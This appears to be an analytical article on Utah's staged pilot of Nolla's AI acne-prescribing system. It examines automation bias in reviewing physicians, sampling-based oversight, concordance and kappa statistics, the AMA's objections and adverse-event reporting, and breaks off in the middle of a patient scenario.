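In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

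In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave written cases of patients with acute breathing failure to 457 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered that by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not reliably help, although developers often propose such explanations as the remedy.

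Training doesn't seem to stop physicians from following incorrect AI advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. One group received correct advice from a chatbot and scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

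*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that good AI support made clinicians more accurate at reading skin images, while faulty support misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

None of these experiments reproduced Nolla's review. Acne is easier to recognize than most of the conditions they used, and Nolla's physicians know that checking the AI is their whole task. Both facts should reduce the bias. But the researchers made their AI err far more often than Nolla's is likely to, and reviewers can miss a larger share of mistakes as mistakes get rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If Nolla's AI is nearly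 always right, the physicians could easily fall into the habit of approving its decisions without checking them carefully.

Fadul, who is on the physician team overseeing the pilot, spoke to KSL about Stage 1. He called the first hundred patients "really critically important", but also said that Nolla had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases and that "this is just a chance to do it live". He may well be right about the software, but his comments are a little worrying because a reviewer who expects to confirm a good system is less likely to notice when it fails.

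One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until each physician has recorded a diagnosis and treatment. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested a version of this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. This method has a drawback in treating patients, since people also reject good advice, but it is clearly better for testing an AI because it shows what physicians would have done without the AI's answer.

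Nolla could also mix invented cases with known mistakes into the physicians' queue, as airport security services do with images of weapons. If the physicians caught 18 of 20 planted mistakes, Nolla and the state could estimate the miss rate at about 10 percent instead of guessing. This would add little work, because Stage 1 involves only about 200 reviews over four weeks, or roughly 50 a week.

### Who the reviewers are and what happens when they disagree

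The Office describes the Stage 1 reviewers as "two independent Utah-licensed physicians". This could mean independent of Nolla or only of each other. Nolla says they "independently review" each prescription, which supports the narrower meaning. At least one overseeing physician, Fadul, also has a position at the company. Nolla probably employs or pays the others too, though neither Nolla nor the Office has said so publicly.

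The reviewing physicians' ties to Nolla are normal in medicine, where most physicians work for an organization with a financial interest in their decisions. A company doctor can still be strict, and the physician whose name is on the prescription could lose their license. But the pilot adds an unusual pressure, because the reviewers' approvals also determine whether Nolla may move to a cheaper stage. This gives physicians a reason unrelated to the patient to approve a borderline case. It would be safer if at least one of the two physicians had no ties to the company.

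Since both physicians must approve a prescription, one refusal should block it. This rule is cautious, but it also blocks more good prescriptions. If each physician independently rejects 5% of good prescriptions, nearly 10% of them are blocked.

Neither the Office nor Nolla says what happens to the patient after a split decision. A third physician could decide, as commonly happens in European breast screening when two radiologists disagree about a mammogram. The two physicians could also discuss the case, or the patient could move to an ordinary consultation. Discussion is the weakest option for testing the AI, because the more senior physician may persuade the other, and the case would then be recorded as agreement.

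### Stage 2: the AI sends, and a physician checks within a week

In Stage 2, a physician still reviews every case, but only after the AI has sent the prescription, so the patient may already have started treatment. If prescriptions go out evenly through the week and the physician reviews them in one weekly session, the average wait for review is three and a half days and the longest is seven.

A physician who reviews a prescription after it is sent can still cancel it if the pharmacy has not filled it, tell the patient to stop taking the drug, or choose another one. KSL reported that Nolla can have the medicine sent directly to the patient instead of a local pharmacy. The review may then happen before the parcel arrives. But if the medicine arrives first, the patient may take a dose before the review. The physician also has to reach the patient, who may not read a message in the app.

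With most acne creams, a few days of the wrong treatment is not very serious. According to TechSpot, the AI chooses from eight approved medicines, and Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said their adverse effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. That slightly understates the risk, because clindamycin has been linked to rare bowel inflammation, but irritation and dryness are the usual problems within a week.

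Suppose that this time the AI overlooks the deep lumps along the jaw of Ben, the invented patient from earlier, and scores him 3.2, low enough to treat. In Stage 1, two physicians see his photographs before he gets any medication, and one of them will probably stop the prescription. In Stage 2, he may use the cream for several nights before a physician sees the lumps and refers him for stronger treatment. The mistake would then delay his referral by a few days and perhaps cost him the price of a tube.

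Stage 2 also has one reviewer per case instead of two. Assuming the same 20% miss rate as before, that physician would catch four of every five mistakes. The physician may also be more reluctant to intervene, because changing a treatment in Stage 2 means telling a patient that the first prescription was wrong, which is harder than withholding approval in Stage 1. A physician might well leave in place a borderline prescription that they would have rejected before it was issued.

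Stage 2 works well for finding recurring faults. If 400 patients join over eight weeks, a physician sees about 50 new cases a week. A fault that affects 2% of patients would appear about once a week, and a physician would review nearly every instance. The state might learn more from Stage 2 than from Stage 1, because the prescriptions going out are the AI's own.

The Office's general description of its pilots doesn't fit Stage 2. In answer to the question "Will an AI tool diagnose me?", the Office says that where it authorizes diagnostic support, a licensed clinician "reviews the work before it changes anyone's care". This is true of Stage 1, but in Stage 2 the AI's diagnosis changes a patient's care before any clinician has seen it. The Office adds that pilots start under supervision and "move out of it on evidence, not on schedule". That may explain the discrepancy, but a patient who reads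 the first statement and joins in Stage 2 could still reasonably believe that a doctor approved their prescription.

The Office has since proposed a definition of review that would exclude Stage 2's weekly checks, because they take place after the AI's output reaches the patient. The definition appears in draft legislation on clinical AI that the Office published on 24 November 2026, prepared with state representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient.

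The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system only drafts or suggests, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Nolla's software is close to assistive in Stage 1. In Stage 2 it resembles a directive system, because it follows preapproved pathways and a physician reviews every case later. It also matches the description of an autonomous system at that stage. Stage 3 fits the autonomous class best, since no physician reviews most of its cases. The draft is not law, and the Office calls it "not set in stone", but it suggests that the state sees a large difference between reviewing an action before it is taken and reviewing it afterward.

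### Stage 3: a monthly sample

In Stage 3, a physician reviews at least 10% of the month's prescriptions. If Nolla chooses a 10% sample at random, there is a 90% chance that any given faulty prescription is left out. If the month has *n* faulty prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The last column also assumes that the physician overlooks 20% of the faults in the sample.

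| Faulty prescriptions in the month | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Chance that the physician notices at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% |
| 22 | 90% | 84% |

It takes about 22 faulty prescriptions in a month to give the sample a 90% chance of containing one. These figures are about the same whether the five faulty prescriptions are among 200 or 5,000, even though the first would be a poor record and the second an excellent one.

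If a fault continues, the sample will eventually include an example of it. At five faulty prescriptions a month, the chance that this has happened is 79% after three months and 93% after five, by which time 25 patients have received the wrong treatment. A physician who finds a single case of rosacea treated as acne could also easily take it for an isolated error, and the chance that one month's sample includes two or more of the five faulty prescriptions is only 8%.

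For individual patients, the sample offers very little protection. If the AI issues 100 prescriptions and five are faulty, the stages compare as follows, again with a 20% miss rate and unrelated lapses:

| Stage | Faulty prescriptions sent | Corrected by the planned review | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

These are averages, and the Stage 3 figures leave out its other safeguard. A physician also reviews every case with an escalation or a side effect, and the Office requires immediate review of any reported adverse event or "clinical disagreement". If half of the patients with a faulty prescription report a problem, the chance that a physician sees at least one of five faulty prescriptions rises from 41% to 98%. Stage 3 therefore relies mainly on patients' reports to catch faulty prescriptions, and the sample mainly serves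 to find mistakes that nobody reports.

These silent mistakes do happen in acne treatment. For example, when clindamycin is prescribed alone, patients don't notice the bacterial resistance it can cause. Someone with mild rosacea who is treated for acne may see no improvement, decide that creams don't work for them and cancel the subscription. Ben, with his overlooked nodules, has a 10% chance of being in the sample. Otherwise he depends on his weekly check-ins, where a disappointing first month might not look like a mistake.

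Nolla could make its sample much more likely to include a faulty prescription, without reviewing more cases, by focusing on high-risk patients. Suppose that four of the five faulty prescriptions are among the riskiest tenth of patients, such as those with scores just below the cut-off or redness that could be rosacea. If physicians spent half of their reviews on that tenth and the other half on everyone else, the chance of catching at least one would rise from 41% to about 94%. This gain depends on Nolla knowing which patients are risky, so part of the sample should stay random to catch faults among patients it did not flag. Physicians should also review more cases for a while after a software update. The Office sets 10% as a minimum, so the state could ask for all of these changes at modest cost.

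Cost is presumably the reason for Stage 3. If a review takes three minutes and a physician costs $150 an hour, each review costs $7.50. Stage 1 then costs $15 per prescription, about three months of a $4.99 subscription. Stage 2 costs $7.50, and a 10% sample averages 75 cents. These prices are guesses, but if they are roughly right, Nolla could not review every case for long at that subscription price. It has a strong financial reason to reach Stage 3, and patients also benefit if the low price lasts.

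### The American Medical Association's objection

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, objects to what happens after Stage 1. He believes tools like Nolla's should not practice medicine autonomously, according to a Ground News summary that the forum user Responsibility2nd (2026) reposted the day after the launch in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*.

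Whyte had explained his reasons in January, when Utah's refill pilot with Doctronic became public. He told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, and that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as getting the answer. The association has since made this its policy. AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine, and AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out AI.

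Whyte's objection has little force against Stage 1, where two physicians make the final decision, but it applies directly to Stages 2 and 3. On whether AI is prescribing without human oversight, the Office says that no pilot launches without it and that review is "heaviest during initial deployment". That is accurate, but the Office is conceding much of Whyte's point, because he objects to what comes later. The Office also points to patients' free, round-the-clock access to a physician, but this helps patients who suspect a problem more than those who have no reason to doubt the diagnosis.

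The state had faced similar criticism over Doctronic. In an April reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said that the AI must automatically escalate complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for human review. The critics had also warned against letting financial motives override physicians' duty to patients. The department answered that neither it nor the state has any stake beyond finding the best policy for people in Utah. Even if that is true, a company in a pilot clearly has a stake.

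Nolla replies that its preapproved pathways leave the AI very little freedom. "People are right to worry about AI in medicine that nobody can control," Fadul told ASCO AI in Oncology, adding that Nolla built its program to be the opposite. According to the summary that Responsibility2nd reposted, the AI must also hand a case to a doctor when it cannot "confidently select a treatment". These limits rule out bizarre or dangerous prescriptions. They are less useful against an ordinary misdiagnosis, because an AI can classify rosacea as acne with high confidence and then choose a standard acne cream.

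Whyte's argument about context is stronger against replacing office visits than against replacing the remote review that many Americans already use for acne. A dermatologist who sees a patient in person can touch the skin, look at the back and chest, and ask a follow-up question. A physician who reviews photographs and a questionnaire for an online service has much the same information as Nolla's AI.

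Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, takes a position between Whyte's and Nolla's. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Nolla's stages resemble medical training, in which a senior physician first supervises a trainee directly and later reviews some of the work after it is done. A dermatologist trains for years after medical school, while Nolla's AI could reach Stage 3 after 12 weeks and about 500 patients. But a system that treats one condition with eight creams needs much less training than a dermatologist, and its developers can test it on thousands of past cases in a day. Bressman's standard is sensible for this pilot, and meeting it would require better evidence about the AI's mistakes than physicians' approvals alone can provide.

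### Which stage the pilot has reached

As of early December 2026, neither Nolla nor the Office appears to have announced which stage the pilot is in. If it started on 5 October, as KSL reported, the four-week minimum for Stage 1 ended on 2 November. Eight weeks in Stage 2 would make 28 December the earliest date for Stage 3. The pilot should still be in Stage 1 or Stage 2, unless the parties have changed the plan.

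The pilot could easily be in Stage 1. To move on, Nolla needs enough patients, in a state of about 3.5 million people, and then the state's written approval. A slow start, one missed hard stop or a few too many disagreements would each keep physicians reviewing every prescription in advance.

The pilot's current stage determines whether two physicians will review a new patient's case before a prescription is issued or one will review it afterwards. The Office's list of authorized pilots gives each pilot's signing date, term and relief, and links to the contract, but according to the Office it does not include the current stage. Anyone can request unpublished information under Utah's public records law, the Government Records Access and Management Act. It would be simpler to show patients the current stage in the app before they pay.

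## Measuring how often the AI and doctors agree

Nolla's reviewing physicians must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases (the concordance rate) before they can review fewer cases. How hard that is depends on what counts as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refers only to a "numeric agreement rate" with the clinicians who check the AI's work, and Nolla's announcement, as ABC News reported it, does not define agreement either. The binding definition should be in Schedule B of the mitigation agreement.

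### What could count as a match

Take Anna, the invented 24-year-old with mild acne. Suppose the AI grades her acne as 2 and selects tretinoin 0.025% cream. A physician who hasn't seen that answer grades it as 3 and writes down tretinoin 0.05%. Whether they agree depends on what Nolla compares:

| What must match | AI | Physician | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Acne | Acne | Yes |
| Severity grade | 2 | 3 | No |
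| Drug | Tretinoin | Tretinoin | Yes |
| Strength | 0.025% | 0.05% | No |
| Acceptable treatment | Tretinoin 0.025% | Would approve it | Yes |

Nolla could also require several of these to match at once, which is much harder to achieve. If the AI matched physicians 97% of the time on each of the first four, and the mismatches were unrelated, all four would match in about 89% of cases (0.97^4).

Nolla probably measures agreement by counting physicians' approvals. This takes no extra work, because physicians must approve or refuse every prescription in Stage 1. It is also sensible in one respect, because guidelines allow several treatments for mild acne, and requiring an exact match with the physician's choice would penalize the AI for choosing one good cream over another.

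But what 95% means depends on how agreement is defined. If the physicians wrote down their own treatment first and the AI matched it exactly 95% of the time, that would be very good, and many of the mismatches would be trivial. If they only had to find the AI's choice acceptable, 95% means they considered one prescription in 20 unfit to send. At 1,000 prescriptions a month in Stage 3, about 50 patients a month would get a treatment a physician would have refused.

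A physician might also approve a prescription after changing the strength of a cream or adding a warning about sunlight. Nolla could record that as agreement, disagreement or something in between.

### Which cases and whose opinions count

Stage 1 has two reviewers per case, so Nolla needs a rule for combining their opinions. This table shows how often each physician must agree with the AI for the combined rate to reach 95%, assuming their disagreements are unrelated:

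| Rule for counting a case as agreement | Rate each physician needs |
|---|---|
| Both physicians agree with the AI | 97.5% |
| Each review counts separately | 95% |
| At least one physician agrees with the AI | 78% |

Under the most lenient rule, which requires only one physician to agree, the AI could pass even if each physician disagreed with it more than a fifth of the time. This rule has a precedent in Utah's Doctronic refill pilot, where at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the refills the AI recommended, according to a review quoted by Human Progress. Since both of Nolla's physicians must approve a prescription before it goes out, it would be natural to count agreement only when both agree with the AI.

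The agreement rate also depends on whether Nolla counts cases in which the AI declines to prescribe. In the same review, the AI recommended a refill in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, and reviewing physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations. Combining the two groups gives an agreement rate of about 89%. Nolla's AI could reach a high agreement rate on prescriptions by escalating every difficult patient. Doing so would be safe, but the rate would then be a poor measure of how well the AI handles difficult cases.

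In Stage 3, Nolla must keep its random sample separate from the cases that physicians review because of an escalation or side effect. Suppose physicians agree with 96 of 100 randomly chosen prescriptions and 30 of 50 flagged ones. The random sample alone gives the better estimate of agreement for all patients, 96%. Pooling the two groups gives 84%, which is too low because flagged cases are more likely to have problems.

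### Nolla's evidence from before launch

Nolla has made two claims about earlier testing. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested "10,000 plus cases" before the pilot. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla also said that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations "in real-world cases". It is unclear from these statements whether both claims describe the same test.

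If the AI and doctors agreed in 9,600 of 10,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95.6% to 96.4%, so chance is not much of a concern. However, a large number of cases does not correct a flaw in how the company chose them or how clinicians reviewed them. Nolla does not appear to have published the study design, so it is unclear who the patients were, what counted as agreement, and whether the developers had already used the same cases to train the AI.

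The 96% figure is for agreement with "treatment recommendations", which suggests that it does not measure diagnosis or severity separately. The "licensed clinicians" could include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whereas the pilot's 95% target refers to physicians. The clinicians presumably saw the AI's recommendations before agreeing with them. Nolla's existing American service already had clinicians review treatment plans, so the figure most likely comes from its record of how often they accepted the AI's plan. Such a record would be useful evidence that the AI rarely suggests something outlandish, but automation bias could have raised the rate.

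Nolla has not clearly identified the reviewers either. In August, Nolla Health (2026) named two physicians, Michael Ednie and Michael Policastro, as providing clinical oversight, and three others, including Fadul, as medical advisors. These roles do not establish that any of them judged the test cases.

The company has registered at least one study with a more informative design. The listing, Decentrialz's *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis* (2026), describes a test of Nolla's AIMD.1 system with 30 clinicians. In one part, the clinicians look at single medical images and write ranked lists of possible diagnoses, so researchers can compare their answers with the AI's instead of asking whether the AI's answer looks right. The study also uses partly synthetic patient simulations. Its full title includes the term "non-inferiority", meaning the researchers want to show that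 the AI is not worse than clinicians by more than a set margin.

Even a good result would be only partial evidence about the Utah pilot. The study concerns diagnosis rather than the choice of an acne cream, and it is unclear whether AIMD.1 is the system used in Nolla Derm. The images also come from public datasets, which may have been in the AI's training data.

### How much 100 cases can show

If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. With 475 agreements in 500 cases, it narrows to about 93% to 97%. The first result is therefore compatible with physicians disagreeing with the AI in as many as one in nine cases or as few as one in 50.

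Another way to look at this is to ask how often different systems would pass the test:

| True concordance rate | Chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 | Chance of at least 475 agreements in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Almost none |
| 92% | 18% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% |
| 96% | 79% | 89% |
| 97% | 92% | Over 99% |

A 100-case test will usually stop a poor system, but it gives the wrong result fairly often for systems near the threshold. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about one time in six. Nolla's system would fail about one time in five even if its true rate were exactly the 96% that Nolla reports.

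The state could require confidence that the true agreement rate is at least 95%, instead of only an observed 95%. At the usual one-sided 5% level, Nolla would then need 99 agreements in 100 cases, or 484 in 500. An excellent system could easily miss 99 in 100, which is a good reason to use more cases. The "hundreds of cases" the Office describes would be better in this respect than Nolla's 100 patients.

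Those cases should come from different patients, though. If 100 patients each receive a first prescription and two refills, Nolla has 300 cases but much less information than 300 separate patients would provide, because a physician who agrees with a patient's first prescription will probably agree with the refills too.

Repeated attempts also make the test easier to pass. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, each with a new batch of 100 patients. The Office asks for "sustained" concordance, which suggests one good batch should not be enough. Counting all cases since launch, including those from failed attempts, would largely solve the problem.

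### Agreement by chance

The AI and a physician can agree often without either judging individual patients well. Suppose each gives one standard regimen to 90% of patients and one alternative to the other 10%. If they assigned these independently and at random, both would choose the standard regimen for 81% of patients (0.9 × 0.9) and the alternative for 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% of patients by chance.

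The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction for this in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). His measure, kappa, is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 95% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" but admitted that their labels were arbitrary. With only 100 cases, the confidence interval around 0.72 would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.95.

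The underlying table is easier to interpret than kappa. For 200 patients, it would look like this:

| | Physician chooses standard regimen | Physician chooses alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses standard regimen | 175 | 5 |
| AI chooses alternative | 5 | 15 |

The AI and the physician agree on 190 of 200 patients, or 95%. But the physician wanted the alternative for 20 of the 200, and the AI chose it for only 15 of those 20. So the AI matches the physician on 97% of typical patients and 75% of unusual ones. A patient with sensitive skin would reasonably care more about the 75%.

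Software that gave everyone tretinoin would agree with physicians 95% of the time if they also chose tretinoin for 95% of patients, but its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be zero. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic matched physicians in more than 99% of cases. That figure has the same problem, because a system that approved nearly every refill would also score well if most requests should be approved.

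Kappa can also mislead, because a few disagreements can make it very low when nearly all patients need the same treatment. If the AI and the physician each gave the standard regimen to 98% of patients and agreed on 97%, kappa would be about 0.23, even though the AI might be prescribing well. Nolla should therefore publish the full table along with the concordance rate.

This only works if the physician records their own treatment choice. If the physician only approves or refuses the AI's choice, there is no independent choice to put in the table, and a high agreement rate could mean either that the AI is excellent or that the physician approves everything.

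### How often doctors agree with each other

A 95% concordance rate is hard to judge without knowing how often two physicians would agree on the same patients. If they would agree 99% of the time, the AI disagrees with a physician five times as often as a second physician would. If they would agree 85% of the time, an AI that matches a physician in 95% of cases is either predicting that physician's choices unusually well or influencing them.

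The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says on its process page that it expects companies to compare the disagreement between AI and reviewers with a "measured baseline" of disagreement between humans.

Dermatologists often disagree when they answer separately. In *Reliability and accuracy of dermatologists' clinic-based and digital image consultations*, Whited and colleagues (1999) had two dermatologists examine 168 skin lesions in person, and the two named the same most likely diagnosis 54% of the time. For the same examinations, agreement was 92% under a broader definition that also counted matches among the other diagnoses each doctor considered possible. Acne is easier to recognize than many of those lesions, so agreement should be considerably higher in Nolla's pilot.

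Severity is less clear-cut. Even the grading algorithm that Seité and colleagues judged about as good as a dermatologist differed from the majority grade in roughly a third of cases. In *Using Network Oriented Research Assistant (NORA) Technology to Compare Digital Photographic With In-Person Assessment of Acne Vulgaris*, Singer and colleagues (2018) compared phone-photograph and in-person assessments of 60 patients. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 for the IGA grade, 0.81 for the number of inflamed spots, and 0.72 for blackheads and whiteheads. That is good enough for many purposes, but requiring the exact grade to match in 95% of cases would probably be unrealistic.

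Researchers seem to have studied agreement on treatment for mild acne much less. Agreement is probably low if it means choosing the same prescription, since doctors have different habits. Suppose 60% of doctors prefer one regimen, 25% a second and 15% a third, all of them acceptable. Two doctors chosen at random would pick the same regimen only about 45% of the time, even though each might approve the other's choice in nearly every case.

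Nolla's two reviewers could provide the baseline in Stage 1, but for a fair baseline, both physicians must write down their own diagnosis and treatment before they see the AI's. Comparing only their approvals would not be enough. If each physician refused 5% of the AI's prescriptions for unrelated reasons, each would disagree with the AI in 5% of cases, but they would disagree with each other in 9.5%. The AI would then appear to agree with physicians better than they agree with each other. If they always refused the same prescriptions, they would never disagree with each other.

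When both physicians refuse the same prescription, the AI has probably made a real mistake, but when only one refuses, the cause is more likely a difference in preference or a lapse by either physician.

The reviewers' training matters too. The Office requires Utah-licensed physicians but does not mention dermatologists. Fadul's credentials in ASCO AI in Oncology include a fellowship of the American Academy of Family Physicians, so at least one member of the oversight team is a family doctor. Family doctors treat a lot of acne, but they may be less familiar with conditions that resemble it. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. If the same is true of Nolla's AI, a family doctor who disagrees with it will sometimes be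 wrong, and a dermatologist might find AI mistakes that the family doctor missed.

### When agreement is not a benefit

Physicians and the AI can agree and both be wrong, as they would be about Clara, the invented patient who doesn't know she is pregnant. They might also share a bad habit, such as prescribing clindamycin alone. An AI that learned from doctors' past decisions is especially likely to share their habits, and prescriptions that follow a shared bad habit would count as successes in the concordance rate.

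The AI can also be right when it disagrees with a physician. Suppose it detects signs of rosacea and escalates the patient, but a hurried physician thinks the rash is acne. Nolla would record a disagreement even though the AI protected the patient. If the developers adjusted the AI to match physicians more closely, they could raise the concordance rate while making the AI worse.

The agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. A system that differs from physicians in five of 100 cases over whether to use tretinoin 0.025% or 0.05% gets the same 95% as one that prescribes only a cream to five patients with deep nodules. The condition on missed hard stops should catch the second system if the reviewers notice the nodules, but it would not catch rosacea treated as acne unless the protocol has a hard stop for that.

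Nolla could grade each disagreement by the harm it might cause. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, reported incidents in Utah's Doctronic pilot ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" under a published medical risk framework. For acne severity, weighted kappa could similarly treat a difference of two grades as worse than a difference of one. The Office already asks companies for a general description of disputed cases, such as whether they concerned a diagnosis or a prescription, but a count of disagreements by severity would be more useful.

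A third physician could then review the disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the AI. With five disagreements in 100 cases, this would take little time. The review would separate the AI's mistakes from the physicians', but it would not reveal mistakes that the AI and the physicians shared.

### What patients' results would add

Patients' results could reveal some of those shared mistakes. Acne trials commonly count a treatment as successful if the patient's skin is clear or almost clear after 12 weeks and the IGA grade has fallen by at least two. Nolla could easily collect such data because its patients have weekly check-ins and already scan their faces. The monthly reports that Boyd described to KSL include observed outcomes, but he did not specify which ones.

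Improvement alone would not prove much, since acne often improves without an active drug. Stein Gold and colleagues (2023) reported two trials in *Clindamycin phosphate 1.2%/adapalene 0.15%/benzoyl peroxide 3.1% gel for moderate-to-severe acne*. After 12 weeks, about half the patients using the gel met that standard, compared with 20% to 25% of those using an inactive gel. If 30% of Nolla's patients met it, it would be hard to say how many improved because of the AI's choice of treatment.

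Patients who leave would also complicate the comparison. Suppose 200 people start treatment and 80 cancel before week 12. If treatment works for 72 of the remaining 120, Nolla could report a success rate of 60%. If it worked for none of the 80 who left, the rate among everyone who started would be 36%. Patients whose acne isn't improving have a reason to cancel, so Nolla should try to contact patients who cancel and report both rates.

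Nolla should also have clinicians grade a sample of the before-and-after photographs without telling them which is which. If the AI consistently misses nodules, it may also miss them at week 12 and record a success.

The best comparison would randomly assign patients to the AI's plan or a physician's plan. If treatment succeeded for 40% of patients in both groups, a trial would need about 375 patients per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI's success rate was no more than ten percentage points lower. That is too many patients for Stage 1 but could be feasible in Stage 3.

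One smaller trial of remote acne care, *A Randomized Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy of Online Follow-up Visits in the Management of Acne* (Watson and colleagues, 2010), assigned 151 patients to follow-up online or in an office. The number of inflamed spots fell by an average of 6.7 online and 9.4 in the office. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for office visits. Dermatologists handled both kinds of visit, so the trial is better evidence for treating acne from photographs than for letting AI make the decisions.

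### Why concordance is still a reasonable test

Treatment outcomes come too late to guide the early stages. A patient who started treatment on 5 October 2026 would reach week 12 on 28 December, the earliest date Stage 3 could begin. By then, patients who joined in Stage 2 would have had at most eight weeks of treatment. The state could wait for outcomes, but physicians can judge a prescription within minutes, and an agreement rate of 80% in the first 100 cases would reveal a serious problem long before patients' skin had time to improve.

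Concordance also relies on earlier trials, which have shown that these creams work for people with acne, so Nolla does not need to prove that again. If the AI recognizes acne as well as a physician and chooses an equally suitable cream, its patients should do about as well as the physician's, provided they use the cream properly. Someone who would otherwise see a physician benefits from getting the same decision at a lower price.

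This argument depends on the physicians making their own decisions, which is another reason to hide the AI's answer from them at first. If each blind assessment added two minutes, the 200 reviews in Stage 1 would take less than seven extra hours.

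## Reporting harm within 24 hours and checking the company's figures

Nolla must tell state regulators within 24 hours about any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that such an event also stops the AI from prescribing on its own and returns all cases to physician review. The 24-hour deadline is shorter than the 15 calendar days a drug manufacturer has to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction.

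A company would normally report milder harm in the monthly data reports that the Office describes on its process page. These reports cover adverse events in general, and a company can also report an event between them. For example, a week of peeling from tretinoin would normally appear in the monthly figures, but the state should hear within a day about an allergic reaction that made it hard to breathe.

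The FAQ is only a summary. Nolla's mandatory reporting duties are in Section 6(H) of the contract, and that section's wording binds the company if it differs from the FAQ.

### What counts as severe

The Office's 24-hour rule refers to "severe" adverse events, while Nolla's condition for moving to the next stage refers to "serious" ones. In drug safety, "severe" describes how intense a reaction is, and "serious" describes its consequences, such as death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Read strictly, the 24-hour rule would cover a badly blistered face but might not cover a night in hospital with moderate diarrhea. The Office almost certainly wants reports of both, but the FAQ does not define "severe".

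Whether an event counts when the treatment didn't cause it matters more. Under the usual definition, an adverse event is any harm during treatment, whatever the cause. Suppose 3% of young adults go into hospital each year. If Nolla followed 500 patients for 12 weeks each, three or four of them would go into hospital for appendicitis, car crashes and so on, and the chance of no admissions would be only about 3%. If all of these counted, they would repeatedly pause the pilot and probably keep it from reaching Stage 3.

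Someone therefore has to judge whether the treatment could be responsible. The FAQ does not specify who, but Nolla will normally see the facts first, and a pause costs it money. It would be safer for Nolla to report every hospital stay within 24 hours and let a physician working for the state decide which ones matter.

That judgment can be difficult. In a trial of tretinoin cream for preventing skin cancer in 1,131 veterans, the investigators stopped treatment six months early because more patients had died in the tretinoin group. Weinstock and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Topical tretinoin therapy and all-cause mortality* that the cream was unlikely to have caused the deaths. Deaths will be much rarer among acne patients, most of whom are far younger, but regulators may still have to act before they know what caused an event.

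The other two triggers are also open to interpretation. A missed hard stop should count as a critical system failure, even if the patient never uses the medication. Pausing the AI after a data breach makes sense if an intruder could have altered patients' records or the treatment rules, but physician review would not help if the intruder only copied billing details.

### From a reaction to a pause

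David, another invented patient, is 27 and joins in Stage 3. The AI prescribes a gel containing clindamycin, which in rare cases can inflame the bowel. His case might unfold like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | David develops bad diarrhea |
| Saturday | A hospital admits him, and he doesn't think to mention an acne gel |
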